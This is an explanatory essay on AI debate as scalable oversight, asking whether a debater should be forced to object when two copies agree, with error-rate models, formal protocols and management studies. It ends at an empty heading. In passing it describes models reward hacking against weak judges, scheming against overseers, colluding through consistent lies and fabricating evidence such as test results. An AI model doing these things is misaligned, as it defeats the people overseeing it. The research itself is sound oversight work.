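# Should AI debaters be made to disagree when they agree?

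## What it means to make AI debaters disagree

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, which has become one of the main ideas in scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback on work that is too hard for people to check directly. Debate is useful because the systems disagree, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. But two copies of one model can easily agree, and a designer must then choose whether to order one of them to object or to let the agreement stand.

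Suppose a strong model writes a program for a contest problem, and two copies of the model read it and say it is correct. A weaker model must accept or reject the program, and nobody has the hidden test cases that would settle the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, created a similar situation using 976 contest problems. One of their strong models solved 74% of the problems on its own, and the smaller model that judged it solved 65%.

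When both copies agree, they may be right, or they may have missed the same bug. Missing the same bug is a shared error, in which two models give the same wrong answer and so no disagreement exposes it. The judge can also err, by accepting a faulty program (wrongful acceptance) or rejecting a sound one (wrongful rejection). An order to object is meant to reduce wrongful acceptance, but it may do so by adding wrongful rejections.

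### Why a weak judge needs help

The judge could try to solve the problem itself and compare results, but it is the weaker programmer and will often fail on the problems where it most needs an answer. Otherwise, it has to judge the program by how it looks. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's work on debate in late 2019, that a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Using an expert judge only partly solves this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) concludes that even an expert would find it very difficult to directly judge the full output of AI agents that carry out open-ended analyses from a high-level description.

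The obvious remedy is an explanation from a system that understands the program. Here, an AI system that argues before the judge is called an advocate, or a critic if its task is to assess another system's answer. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer unopposed, though the judge may ask questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Experimenters often assign the answer, so that the advocate defends the wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a simulated worst case, in which human feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

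In open consultancy, the advocate picks the answer. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argued that this can work even with AIs that may be scheming against their overseers, as long as training makes their answers and justifications as convincing as possible. With the contest program, an open consultant is one of the two copies explaining the code to the judge. If that copy has missed the bug, its explanation will be fluent but wrong, and the review of earlier experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges side with stronger consultants more often.

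Debate adds a second advocate, who can point to an input on which the program breaks. Much then depends on what the judge does with that information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges correct their mistakes but does not do the same for weaker AI models.

People use the judge's verdict for two purposes. Someone may need it to decide now whether to run the program, or a developer may use it as a reward to train the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did the second in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampling eight votes from a weaker judge on each solution. The model that wrote the solution received *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic received 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes went to the writer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

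Mistaken verdicts matter more in training, because a model repeatedly evaluated by the same judge can learn which faults the judge overlooks. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the model learns to win approval without doing the task better. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a flawed answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. Someone who has a correct program and a deadline might consider the wrongful rejection worse.

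### The rules of the 2018 game

In its simplest form, the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both advocates see a question, *q*.
2. They state their answers, *a*₀ and *a*₁, which may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which advocate wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each advocate maximises its own chance of winning, and one advocate's win is the other's loss.

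The original proposal does not require the debaters to disagree. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues count the freedom to argue for the same thing as a strength. No debater earns a reward for fooling the judge, and the training does not explicitly teach deception.

When the advocates agree, one must still win, and the judge might be told to choose whichever "said the most useful true thing". If both copies call the program correct, the verdict ranks two defences of the program and reveals little about the program itself. The incentive to win should expose bugs, because an advocate that finds a failing input is more likely to win if it answers "incorrect" and shows the input. Two copies that merely follow a prompt lack this incentive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of two advocates that training has made good at winning.

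All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The contest program shows why someone might believe it. To call a program correct is to make a claim about every possible input, and a single failing input refutes it. Let Alice, the first advocate, put forward a program *x*, and let Bob, the second, choose an input *y*. The judge performs a simple check, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), whose value is 1 if the program handles that input properly. Alice has a winning move only if

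∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that some program *x* passes the check for every *y* that Bob might choose. The judge looks at one input only, but the failure of a strong opponent to find a bad one is evidence about all the others.

Longer debates add more alternations of "there exists" and "for all", which in theory greatly extends what a judge can settle. If a judge can make only quick checks and hears one unopposed argument, they can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with proofs that are easy to check. With perfect play and enough rounds of debate, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and say experiments are needed to tell whether the central claim holds in any particular setting.

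The claim matters a good deal when an advocate is ordered to object. If lies are easy to refute, the other copy can refute a made-up complaint about a correct program by tracing the input and showing that the output is right, and the order has only wasted time. But if the judge cannot follow the trace, the complaint may well succeed.

Although the rules let the advocates choose their sides, the experiments in the 2018 paper assigned them. Two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to an image classifier that served as judge. One player had to claim the right digit and the other a wrong one, and with six pixels the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Assigning the sides made it possible to test whether an honest player beats a liar. If the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and training an agent to play optimally would make it honest.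 For games between people, Irving and colleagues suggest assigning the sides at random, since both players might otherwise choose to tell the truth. A test like this needs an experimenter who already knows the right answer. Nobody knows it for the contest program, and the advocate told to object there may be right.

Irving and colleagues considered dropping the contest and rewarding both advocates whenever both act honestly, but this seemed to make matters worse. Without a prior definition of honesty, two advocates could collude by telling lies that sound consistent. They also point out that the debate can be skipped after training, by stopping after step 2 and taking the answer. Users might then never see an objection, and an order to object would affect them only through what the model learned from it.

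### What a designer can do when the advocates agree

When the two copies both answer "correct", the bluntest response is assigned disagreement, in which the protocol gives them opposite sides whatever they believe. One copy argues that the program works and the other that it fails. The second copy's objection is manufactured dissent, which comes from someone who would have agreed if nobody had told or paid them to object, whereas genuine dissent comes from someone who believes the objection. Belief is hard to define for a language model, so a common stand-in is the answer the model gives when asked alone.

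In their main debates, Kenton and colleagues (2024) assigned each debater one of two answers to defend, only one of which was correct. What the judge knows about the arrangement also matters. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that exactly one of the two players was trying to be helpful and make true claims. A judge who knows that an objection would have been made in any case learns nothing from the fact that it was made, and has to weigh its content.

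Open debate lets one advocate, the protagonist, argue for the answer it prefers, and assigns the opposite answer to the other, the antagonist. Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied this by reusing their assigned debates, labelling as protagonist the side that matched the model's own answer to the question. For the contest program, one copy of the model defends the answer it believes, and the other argues against that answer even though it believes it too.

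Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a similar training set-up and tried two prompts for the critic. One instructed it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and the other to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic received a reward of 1 − *r* with both prompts, so the reward still favoured objecting even when the instructions permitted agreement.

A free critic may agree or disagree, and in the protocol of Elasky and colleagues its reward does not favour either choice. The critic commits to "agree" or "disagree" before the speeches begin and cannot switch afterwards, and both advocates can win or both can lose. In the running example the critic agrees, and the judge receives a second endorsement of the program. This avoids invented faults in sound programs, but it also leaves errors that both advocates share uncaught. Kenton and colleagues (2024)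 had left something similar to future work, an open debate in which both advocates choose freely and may choose the same answer.

Another option, sampled disagreement, is to collect the models' answers first and hold a debate only where they differ. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied only questions on which two models gave different answers and at least one was right. This restriction allows a clean comparison between protocols, but it excludes cases like the contest program and any error the models share.

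Sampling determines where a disagreement comes from, but not whether the advocates may give it up. In the 2018 game, an advocate that abandons its answer should lose. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win. Jiang and colleagues compare this kind of debate with a protocol they call disagreement resolution, which has nothing to resolve if two copies agree from the start. After each exchange, the advocates look for the crux, the premise or step on which they really differ, and each one either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion stops when the answers match or the turns run out. It can end with both advocates right, both wrong (an "agreement trap"), or the two still disagreeing. The analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the advocates agree on, so the result depends heavily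 on the advocates.

The designer can also skip the debate. The agreed answer then passes without review, the judge decides alone, or one copy defends the answer in open consultancy. This takes few resources and produces no false objections, but it gives up the chance that a copy told to look for faults would have found the bug.

### The same choices in management research

Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, wanted a planning method that would expose a plan's assumptions so that managers could reconsider them. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of such methods from the next fifty years. Most of the AI protocols have a rough counterpart among these methods.

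| AI protocol | What the copies do with the program | Nearest management method |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One copy defends it and nobody replies | Expert approach: managers decide from a plan that staff experts propose |
| Critic | A second copy looks for faults and need not write another program | Devil's advocacy: someone attacks the plan without having to offer another |
| Two assigned answers | One copy argues "correct", the other "incorrect" | Dialectical inquiry: a plan meets a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions |
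| Convergence | The copies discuss until they share an answer | Consensus method: members talk freely until all can accept one decision |

The third row fits least well. A counter-plan is a full alternative, so a closer parallel would be a second program built on a different method, and "incorrect" by itself is nearer to devil's advocacy. A counter-plan may also be the better plan, but in most debate experiments with assigned sides, the experimenters know that one of the answers is false. The free critic, who may simply agree, has no real counterpart in the table, because a devil's advocate has to object.

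The larger difference is that in the human methods, the group that hears the dissent usually makes the decision as well. The Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams* describes a dialectical inquiry in which one group presents a plan, another presents a counter-plan, and a review group that includes the senior manager listens to both. All of them then pool the assumptions, discard the weak ones and write a new plan together. An AI judge picks from what the advocates present and does not write a third program with them. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, report that groups using either conflict method made better decisions than consensus groups. Part of that benefit may come from taking part in the argument, which an AI judge does not do.

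Some of the human studies are closer to AI debate. In devil's advocacy as The Open University describes it, the key decision makers may only watch the confrontation or read a written critique. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) gave people a critique of a company's strategy in writing or on videotape and then asked for their recommendations, which is close to what a judge does with a transcript. Fjermestad found that the effects of the conflict methods depend on whether people take part actively or passively, so the passive experiments are the safer guide to how an AI judge would respond.

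## When an objection to an agreed answer should help, in theory

An order to object is worth giving if it exposes more wrong answers than it discredits right ones. Suppose two advocates agree, and let *q* be the chance that their answer is wrong. A forced objection makes the judge more likely to reject the answer, by an added chance *b* if the answer is wrong and *a* if it is right. The order then prevents a wrongful acceptance with probability *qb* and causes a wrongful rejection with probability (1 − *q*)*a*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, forcing helps when

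*qb* > (1 − *q*)*a*, which is the same as *q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge has *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.1. The break-even point is then 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so ordering an objection helps if more than one in seven agreed answers is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose two advocates answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The share of agreed answers that are wrong, *q*, is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. Out of 1,000 agreed answers, about 59 are wrong and 941 are right. Forced objections lead the judge to reject 35 of the wrong answers and 94 of the right ones, so accuracy on agreed cases falls by about 6 points.

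Errors are rarely independent, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models accept the same false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In the example this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, and the chance that both are right is 0.64 + 0.16*ρ*.

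| Error correlation | Advocates agree | *q* | Effect of forcing on agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 68% | 5.9% | −5.9 points |
| 0.4 | 81% | 12.9% | −1.0 point |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14.3% (1/7) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 17.9% | +2.6 points |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 20% | +4.0 points |

With independent errors, right agreed answers outnumber wrong ones by sixteen to one, so *b* would have to be more than sixteen times *a* for an objection to help. If *a* is 0.1, that is impossible, because *b* is a probability and would have to exceed 1.6. The case for forcing disagreement is also weaker when the advocates are more accurate. If each is right 95% of the time, *q* is only 5% even when their errors are identical.

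The threshold changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance the more harmful mistake in training. If it counts three times as much, forcing an objection helps when *q* exceeds *a*/(*a* + 3*b*), or about 5.3%, which it does even with independent errors.

The table holds *b* fixed as the correlation rises, which favors forced objections. Two copies often miss the same bug because it is hard to see, and a copy that missed it once may miss it again when told to look. If the copies make identical errors, forcing an objection lowers accuracy once *b* drops below 0.4. A weak judge may also combine a low *b* with a high *a*, and Jiang and colleagues prove, under their own assumptions, that weak judges do better when the advocates are allowed to converge.

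### How often models share an error

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how strongly errors correlate between different models and between repeated samples from one model. The correlation was 0.42 among six models of similar quality, each right between 74% and 86.5% of the time, and 0.80 among samples from a single model. Using the example's values of *b* and *a*, forcing disagreement would lower accuracy by about one point with two different models and raise it by about two and a half points with two copies of the same model.

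These correlations record only whether both models were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer. With more options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which exposes the problem without either being told to object. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. If errors correlate at 0.5 and 60% of joint errors match, *q* in the worked example falls from 1/7 to 1/11, and forcing an objection loses 3.6 points.

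Other experiments come closer to measuring *q*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on those they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. That makes *q* about 9%. Independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagree about many of the items. Two models agree more easily than nine, so a pair's *q* would probably be higher.

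Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, which gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning first. When a typical pair of models both accepted a simple factual statement, it was false less than 3% of the time. On three harder datasets, covering reading comprehension, inference and film reviews, the rate was between 8% and 37%.

The highest estimate of how often an agreed answer is wrong comes from one model's repeated answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That rate is too high for current models on these questions, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the best model in Chen's test answered about 85% of questions from the same benchmark correctly. It may still be a fair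 guide to questions that are as hard for current models as these were for GPT-4.1.

Estimates of *q* run from under 3% to nearly half, so a designer has to measure it on the task at hand, usually without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial method. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and counting these cases gives a minimum for *q*. On the three harder datasets, the typical minimum was between 2% and 11%, below the 1/7 that would justify forcing in the example. The true *q* could still be above 1/7, because the count misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

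Choosing advocates from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Correlation explains only about half of these joint errors, and the rest follow from each model's own error rate.

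Chen ran 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, and all 18 failed on the same five. Some of the models might have rejected faulty solutions to those problems, because a model that cannot write a correct program may still spot the bug in someone else's.

Progress in AI has mixed effects on *q*, because more accurate models make fewer errors but the errors they make are more similar. Kim and colleagues found this greater similarity even between models from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. The judge can also share the error. In Kim and colleagues' tests, model judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answer themselves. An objection then has to overcome the judge's own opinion, which probably lowers *b*.

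### What a copy of the same model can add

A high *q* means there are errors to find, but the advocate ordered to object must be able to find them. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that two models with the same knowledge gain nothing by debating. Young represents what a model knows as a set of directions in an abstract space, and scores an answer by how far it points in one preferred direction. Let *K* be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let *η* measure the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. Debate then improves the best available score by

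Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

If the models know the same things, *η* is 0 and so is the gain. Small differences in knowledge add very little. With *K* = 0.8, an *η* of 0.1 adds 0.006 and an *η* of 0.2 adds 0.025, so doubling the private knowledge roughly quadruples the gain. An *η* of 0.6 adds 0.2. In Young's framework, there is no reason to have a model debate itself, because both sides know the same things. Irving and colleagues had counted using the same model on both sides as an advantage, since it makes the advocates equally capable.

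Different knowledge is not always enough either, because sometimes the best answer combines something only Alice knows with something only Bob knows. Young gives each advocate a bonus for arguing its own position instead of contributing to a joint answer. Once the bonus exceeds the difference between the best joint answer and the best they can reach without cooperating, both advocates argue for their own positions and miss the joint answer. Assigning opposite sides and rewarding only the winner could create such a bonus.

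The argument's weak point for supervision is that Young assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. Such a judge needs no help telling a sound program from a faulty one, so the formula measures only whether debate produces a better answer. But a weak judge may learn a great deal from two copies that know the same things, because one can point to an input the judge would never have tried. Copies also make different mistakes from one run to the next, as Chen's correlation of 0.80 implies, and a second reading catches some of them. Young's result is therefore a good reason to expect little from a second copy when the error comes from something the model does not know, but it is much weaker evidence about careless errors or what the judge can learn.

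### What an order to object destroys

If a critic is free to agree, its decision to object is evidence even before the judge reads its argument. Suppose the critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the judge initially puts the chance that the answer is wrong at 20%. The probability that the answer is wrong and the critic objects is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the probability that the answer is right and the critic objects is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. An objection therefore raises the chance that the answer is wrong to 0.14/0.22, or about 64%, while agreement lowers it to 0.06/0.78, or about 8%.

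A critic that is ordered to object will do so whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge's suspicion that an answer is wrong should stay at 20% until it has checked the content of the objection. A judge that doesn't know about the order may make things worse by treating each objection as voluntary. Its suspicion would then rise to 64% for every answer, and it might reject nearly all of them.

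Ordering the critic to object also discards the information in its agreement. Once a free critic has agreed, *q* in this example is about 8%, well below the break-even point of 1/7. With the earlier *b* and *a*, forcing the same critic to object would then lower accuracy by 4.6 points. A designer could avoid part of this loss by recording the critic's free verdict first and showing it to the judge alongside the forced objection. Knowing that the critic had found nothing wrong at first, the judge could treat the objection as the result of a second search.

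A critic's choice to object is informative only if it objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Rewarding the critic more whenever the judge rejects an answer can weaken that difference, because it also gives the critic a reason to object more often to right answers. As the two rates converge, an objection the critic chose to make becomes as uninformative as one it was forced to make.

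### The case for paid opponents

One reason economists give for paying for opposition anyway is that people look harder for evidence when their pay depends on it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision maker who needs evidence on both sides of a question but cannot observe how hard anyone searches, and pay can depend only on the decision. Evidence for one side alone moves the decision away from the status quo, while evidence for both sides cancels out.

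A numerical example shows why it is hard to motivate a single investigator to search both sides. Suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds 30% of the time, and the investigator earns a bonus if the decision moves. Searching one side moves it with probability 0.3. Searching both moves it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because a second success would cancel the first. The second search adds 0.12, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to make it worthwhile. The expected pay is then 3.5 for work that costs 2. If searches succeeded more than half the time, the second one would make a bonus less likely, and no bonus would persuade the investigator to do both.

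Two advocates avoid this problem. Each searches one side and earns a bonus if that side wins, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A bonus of about 4.8 covers the cost of each search, and the two advocates' expected pay totals 2. In the break-even rule, opposition is a way to raise *b*. Dur and Swank (2001), in *Producing and Manipulating Information*, likewise conclude that a policy maker may prefer an adviser with a stake in the outcome to a consultant who only wants to make a profit.

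Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study parties who already have the evidence. A sceptical buyer can learn the truth from a single seller by assuming the worst about anything the seller leaves out. A naive buyer can't do this, but competition may protect them, because the missing facts come out if someone always gains by correcting a misleading picture. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge is weak by design.

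Both arguments assume that a party can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An advocate who searches and finds nothing therefore has nothing to present, and that silence is informative even though someone paid for the search. A language model, however, can write a persuasive paragraph even when it finds nothing.

Whether the assumption holds for the contest program depends on the form of the objection. An input on which the program fails is hard to fake if the judge can run the program and knows the correct output. A copy ordered to object to a sound program will find no such input, so *a* stays near zero. But if the judge can only read, the copy may describe a bug that does not exist or misstate what the code does at step 200, and AI critics can fabricate evidence such as test results. Then *a* may be large, and more effort may only make the fabrications more convincing.

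The economics paper *A Theory of Advocates* models a biased adviser that misleads a planner when that is useful. The planner finds out after each decision how accurate the advice was, so the adviser has some reason to stay truthful and so keep its influence. A similar approach for AI debate would be to check some verdicts against the truth and penalise critics whose objections turn out to be false. This requires cases that somebody can check, which are scarce where debate is most useful.

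### Objections that a judge can check

Designers of formal debate protocols deal with forgery by restricting what counts as an objection. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to find the place Bob named and three to check it. A false objection fails when the judge checks it, so *a* is zero and ordering Bob to object would do no harm. *b* is the chance that Bob can find the faulty step, and the proof assumes that he can.

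Real advocates have limited computing power, and sometimes neither can find the fault. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test can convince both advocates that she is wrong, but finding which range contains a factor means factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that in classic debate, a debater who cannot identify the flaw loses. So although Bob's objection is genuine and correct, *b* is still close to zero.

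*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by giving the opponent a different task. Alice breaks her answer into sub-claims, and Bob, her opponent, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice will struggle to show that he is mistaken. He can also agree with her by giving high probabilities. The scoring gives him a small reward for doubting her original answer but larger penalties for inaccurate estimates in later rounds, so he does badly if he doubts everything.

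In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the opponent can object by auditing examples at random, without estimating any probabilities. Suppose Alice claims that most papers on a subject support some conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If at most half really do, at least a quarter of the papers on her list are false examples. Bob then has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her by checking one listed paper at random, and at least a 94% chance with ten independent picks. He doesn't need to know which papers are false, or even believe that any are, and Alice will pass the audit if she is honest.

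In exchange, both protocols wrongly reject some answers. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, she loses even if all 50 papers are sound, because a single mistake would overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol also rejects true answers when every practical argument for them is that fragile. The guarantees also depend on the judge ruling correctly on the small claim at the end. If a judge can be fooled about a single paper, a false objection can win there too, and *a* is no longer zero.

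## Management experiments on devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

Management researchers have tested assigned disagreement since the 1970s, mostly on people who had to choose a business strategy. In most comparisons, it produced better plans than free discussion, but researchers still dispute which form works best. These findings are hard to apply to AI debate because a business strategy is rarely right or wrong in the way a program is.

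### From Mason's field study to Cosier's challenge

Mason's 1969 field study started from an existing disagreement. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how the company worked. A decision was due before anyone could test either side's assumptions. Mason presented both cases to the executives himself. He showed that ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, could each support either plan, so the dispute was about assumptions. He kept new evidence out of the debate, and afterwards the executives used the contradictions he had exposed to write a new plan.

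That company already had an opposing view, but Ian Mitroff, Mason's main collaborator, and James Emshoff later turned the method into a routine that does not need one. Planners list the assumptions behind a strategy, negate them whether or not anyone doubts them, and check whether the same data could support a counter-strategy. They then rate all the assumptions by importance and certainty, and build a plan on the ones they find acceptable.

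The field studies suggested that dialectical inquiry helped managers approach messy problems more systematically. But none of them compared it with another method, so they cannot show that the managers would have done worse by just talking things over. Mitroff also saw dialectical inquiry as a way to learn about a problem and invent new options, not to pick the best option from a fixed list, which is what an AI judge usually has to do.

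In 1978, Richard Cosier published two controlled experiments with Ruble and Aplin. In one, 84 MBA students had to predict a quantity from a set of cues. Some of the advice they saw was opposing predictions that the experimenters had programmed in advance, and some of it more or less agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it didn't make their predictions more accurate.

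The other experiment put 108 undergraduates in charge of a simulated shop that sold two products. Over eight rounds they set prices, product mix, advertising and promotions in one of three simulated markets, and were scored on profit. After the second round some students received an expert's plan, some the plan with a critique, some the plan with a counter-plan, and some nothing. In all three markets, students who received the critique earned more than those who received the plan alone or the plan with a counter-plan. They earned more than the students who received nothing in two of the three.

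Simko objects that this experiment contained no structured debate, which Mason and Mitroff regarded as essential. The objection is fair if the experiment is meant to test Mason's method, but it matters less for AI debate, where the judge, like the participants in this experiment, reads arguments that others have written.

In *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981), Cosier argued that people may get the benefit of examining their assumptions even if nobody specifies an alternative course of action, which dialectical inquiry requires.

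Charles Schwenk ran the neatest test of this idea in 1982. He reused a task from an earlier study with Cosier, in which 96 undergraduates predicted a company's price/earnings ratio from its liquidity, inventory turnover and debt relative to equity. Those students read a plan, a plan with a critique, or a plan with a counter-plan. Schwenk completed the set of combinations by adding a fourth condition with both a critique and a counter-plan. The two conditions with a critique did better than the two without, so the critique seems to explain the difference. One possible reason, which Cosier and Schwenk had already suggested, is that two contradictory plans draw readers into choosing between them, while a critique may lead them to go back to the data and form their own assumptions.

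A counter-plan may also make people too cautious. Cosier and Aplin mailed a case and a committee report to planners at the United Way of America, a charity, and asked each to write a plan. Judges consistently gave low ratings to plans by those who had received a counter-plan, and thought these planners avoided risk too much. Each planner worked alone, and Simko suspects the result would have been different if they had argued with one another.

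Not all the early experiments favoured devil's advocacy. In *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980), Cosier found no overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, although results under dialectical inquiry depended on the context of the decision. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether the prediction experiments had represented either method properly.

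### Conflict against consensus

These experiments mostly compared the effects of required disagreement to those of an expert's plan that nobody questioned. When AI debaters agree, a designer would learn more from comparing required disagreement to letting a group reach agreement in its own way. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan made that comparison in 1986.

Groups of MBA students received a business case and had to give recommendations along with the assumptions behind them. In the dialectical inquiry groups, a subgroup received a plan with its assumptions and wrote a counter-plan that negated those assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, the subgroup wrote a critique instead, and the consensus groups simply discussed the case. Management academics then rated the quality of what each group produced.

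According to Simko, the academics rated the recommendations and assumptions of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But students in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

Some of this advantage may come from how the experiment measured success. People using either conflict method are told to look for assumptions and attack them, and the quality of assumptions was one of the two things the researchers scored. The advantage on recommendations is harder to explain this way, because a group could examine its assumptions thoroughly and still recommend something foolish.

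Schweiger and Sandberg compared each group's work with what its members could do individually to find the source of the advantage. The conflict groups produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and according to Simko they also outperformed their best member. The consensus groups did neither. Free discussion therefore added little to what members could do alone, while similar people gained more from working together when told to disagree. Part of that gain probably depends on members having different abilities and knowledge, differences that two copies of one model mostly lack.

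In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning instead of MBA students. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus. Managers in the conflict groups reported reconsidering their own assumptions and recommendations more than those in the consensus groups, but they accepted their group's decision less. The two conflict methods did not differ, whereas dialectical inquiry had done better in 1986.

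As the managers in the study gained experience with any of the three methods, they made better decisions, re-examined their views more critically, reacted more favourably to the process and needed less time. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from single sessions, so it may understate how well a method works once people are used to it.

The finding that conflict makes people unhappy has held up less well than the finding about quality. Priem et al. (1995), in *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, gave a realistic management problem to 19 groups using dialectical inquiry and 19 using consensus. The groups told to argue reached more agreement on the decision, and their members accepted it more readily and were more satisfied with the group. Members may have had fewer objections left because they had already heard and answered them.

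An AI advocate does not need to be content with the verdict, so the morale problem that worried management researchers mostly disappears. But the 1986 consensus groups were more confident in their decisions, even though outsiders rated those decisions lower. A judge supervising two AI advocates who agree could make the same mistake by taking easy agreement as a sign that the answer is good.

Groups that meet online are closer to an AI debate, since their members exchange messages through a computer. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), Fjermestad followed such groups over several sessions and found no difference in decision effectiveness between dialectical inquiry and consensus. Members of the dialectical inquiry groups did feel they had evaluated the problem more deeply. Similarly, Cosier's MBA students in 1978 found conflicting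 advice more helpful, but their predictions were no better.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) conclude from earlier research that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve a group's decision, but the benefit disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

### A critique or a counter-plan

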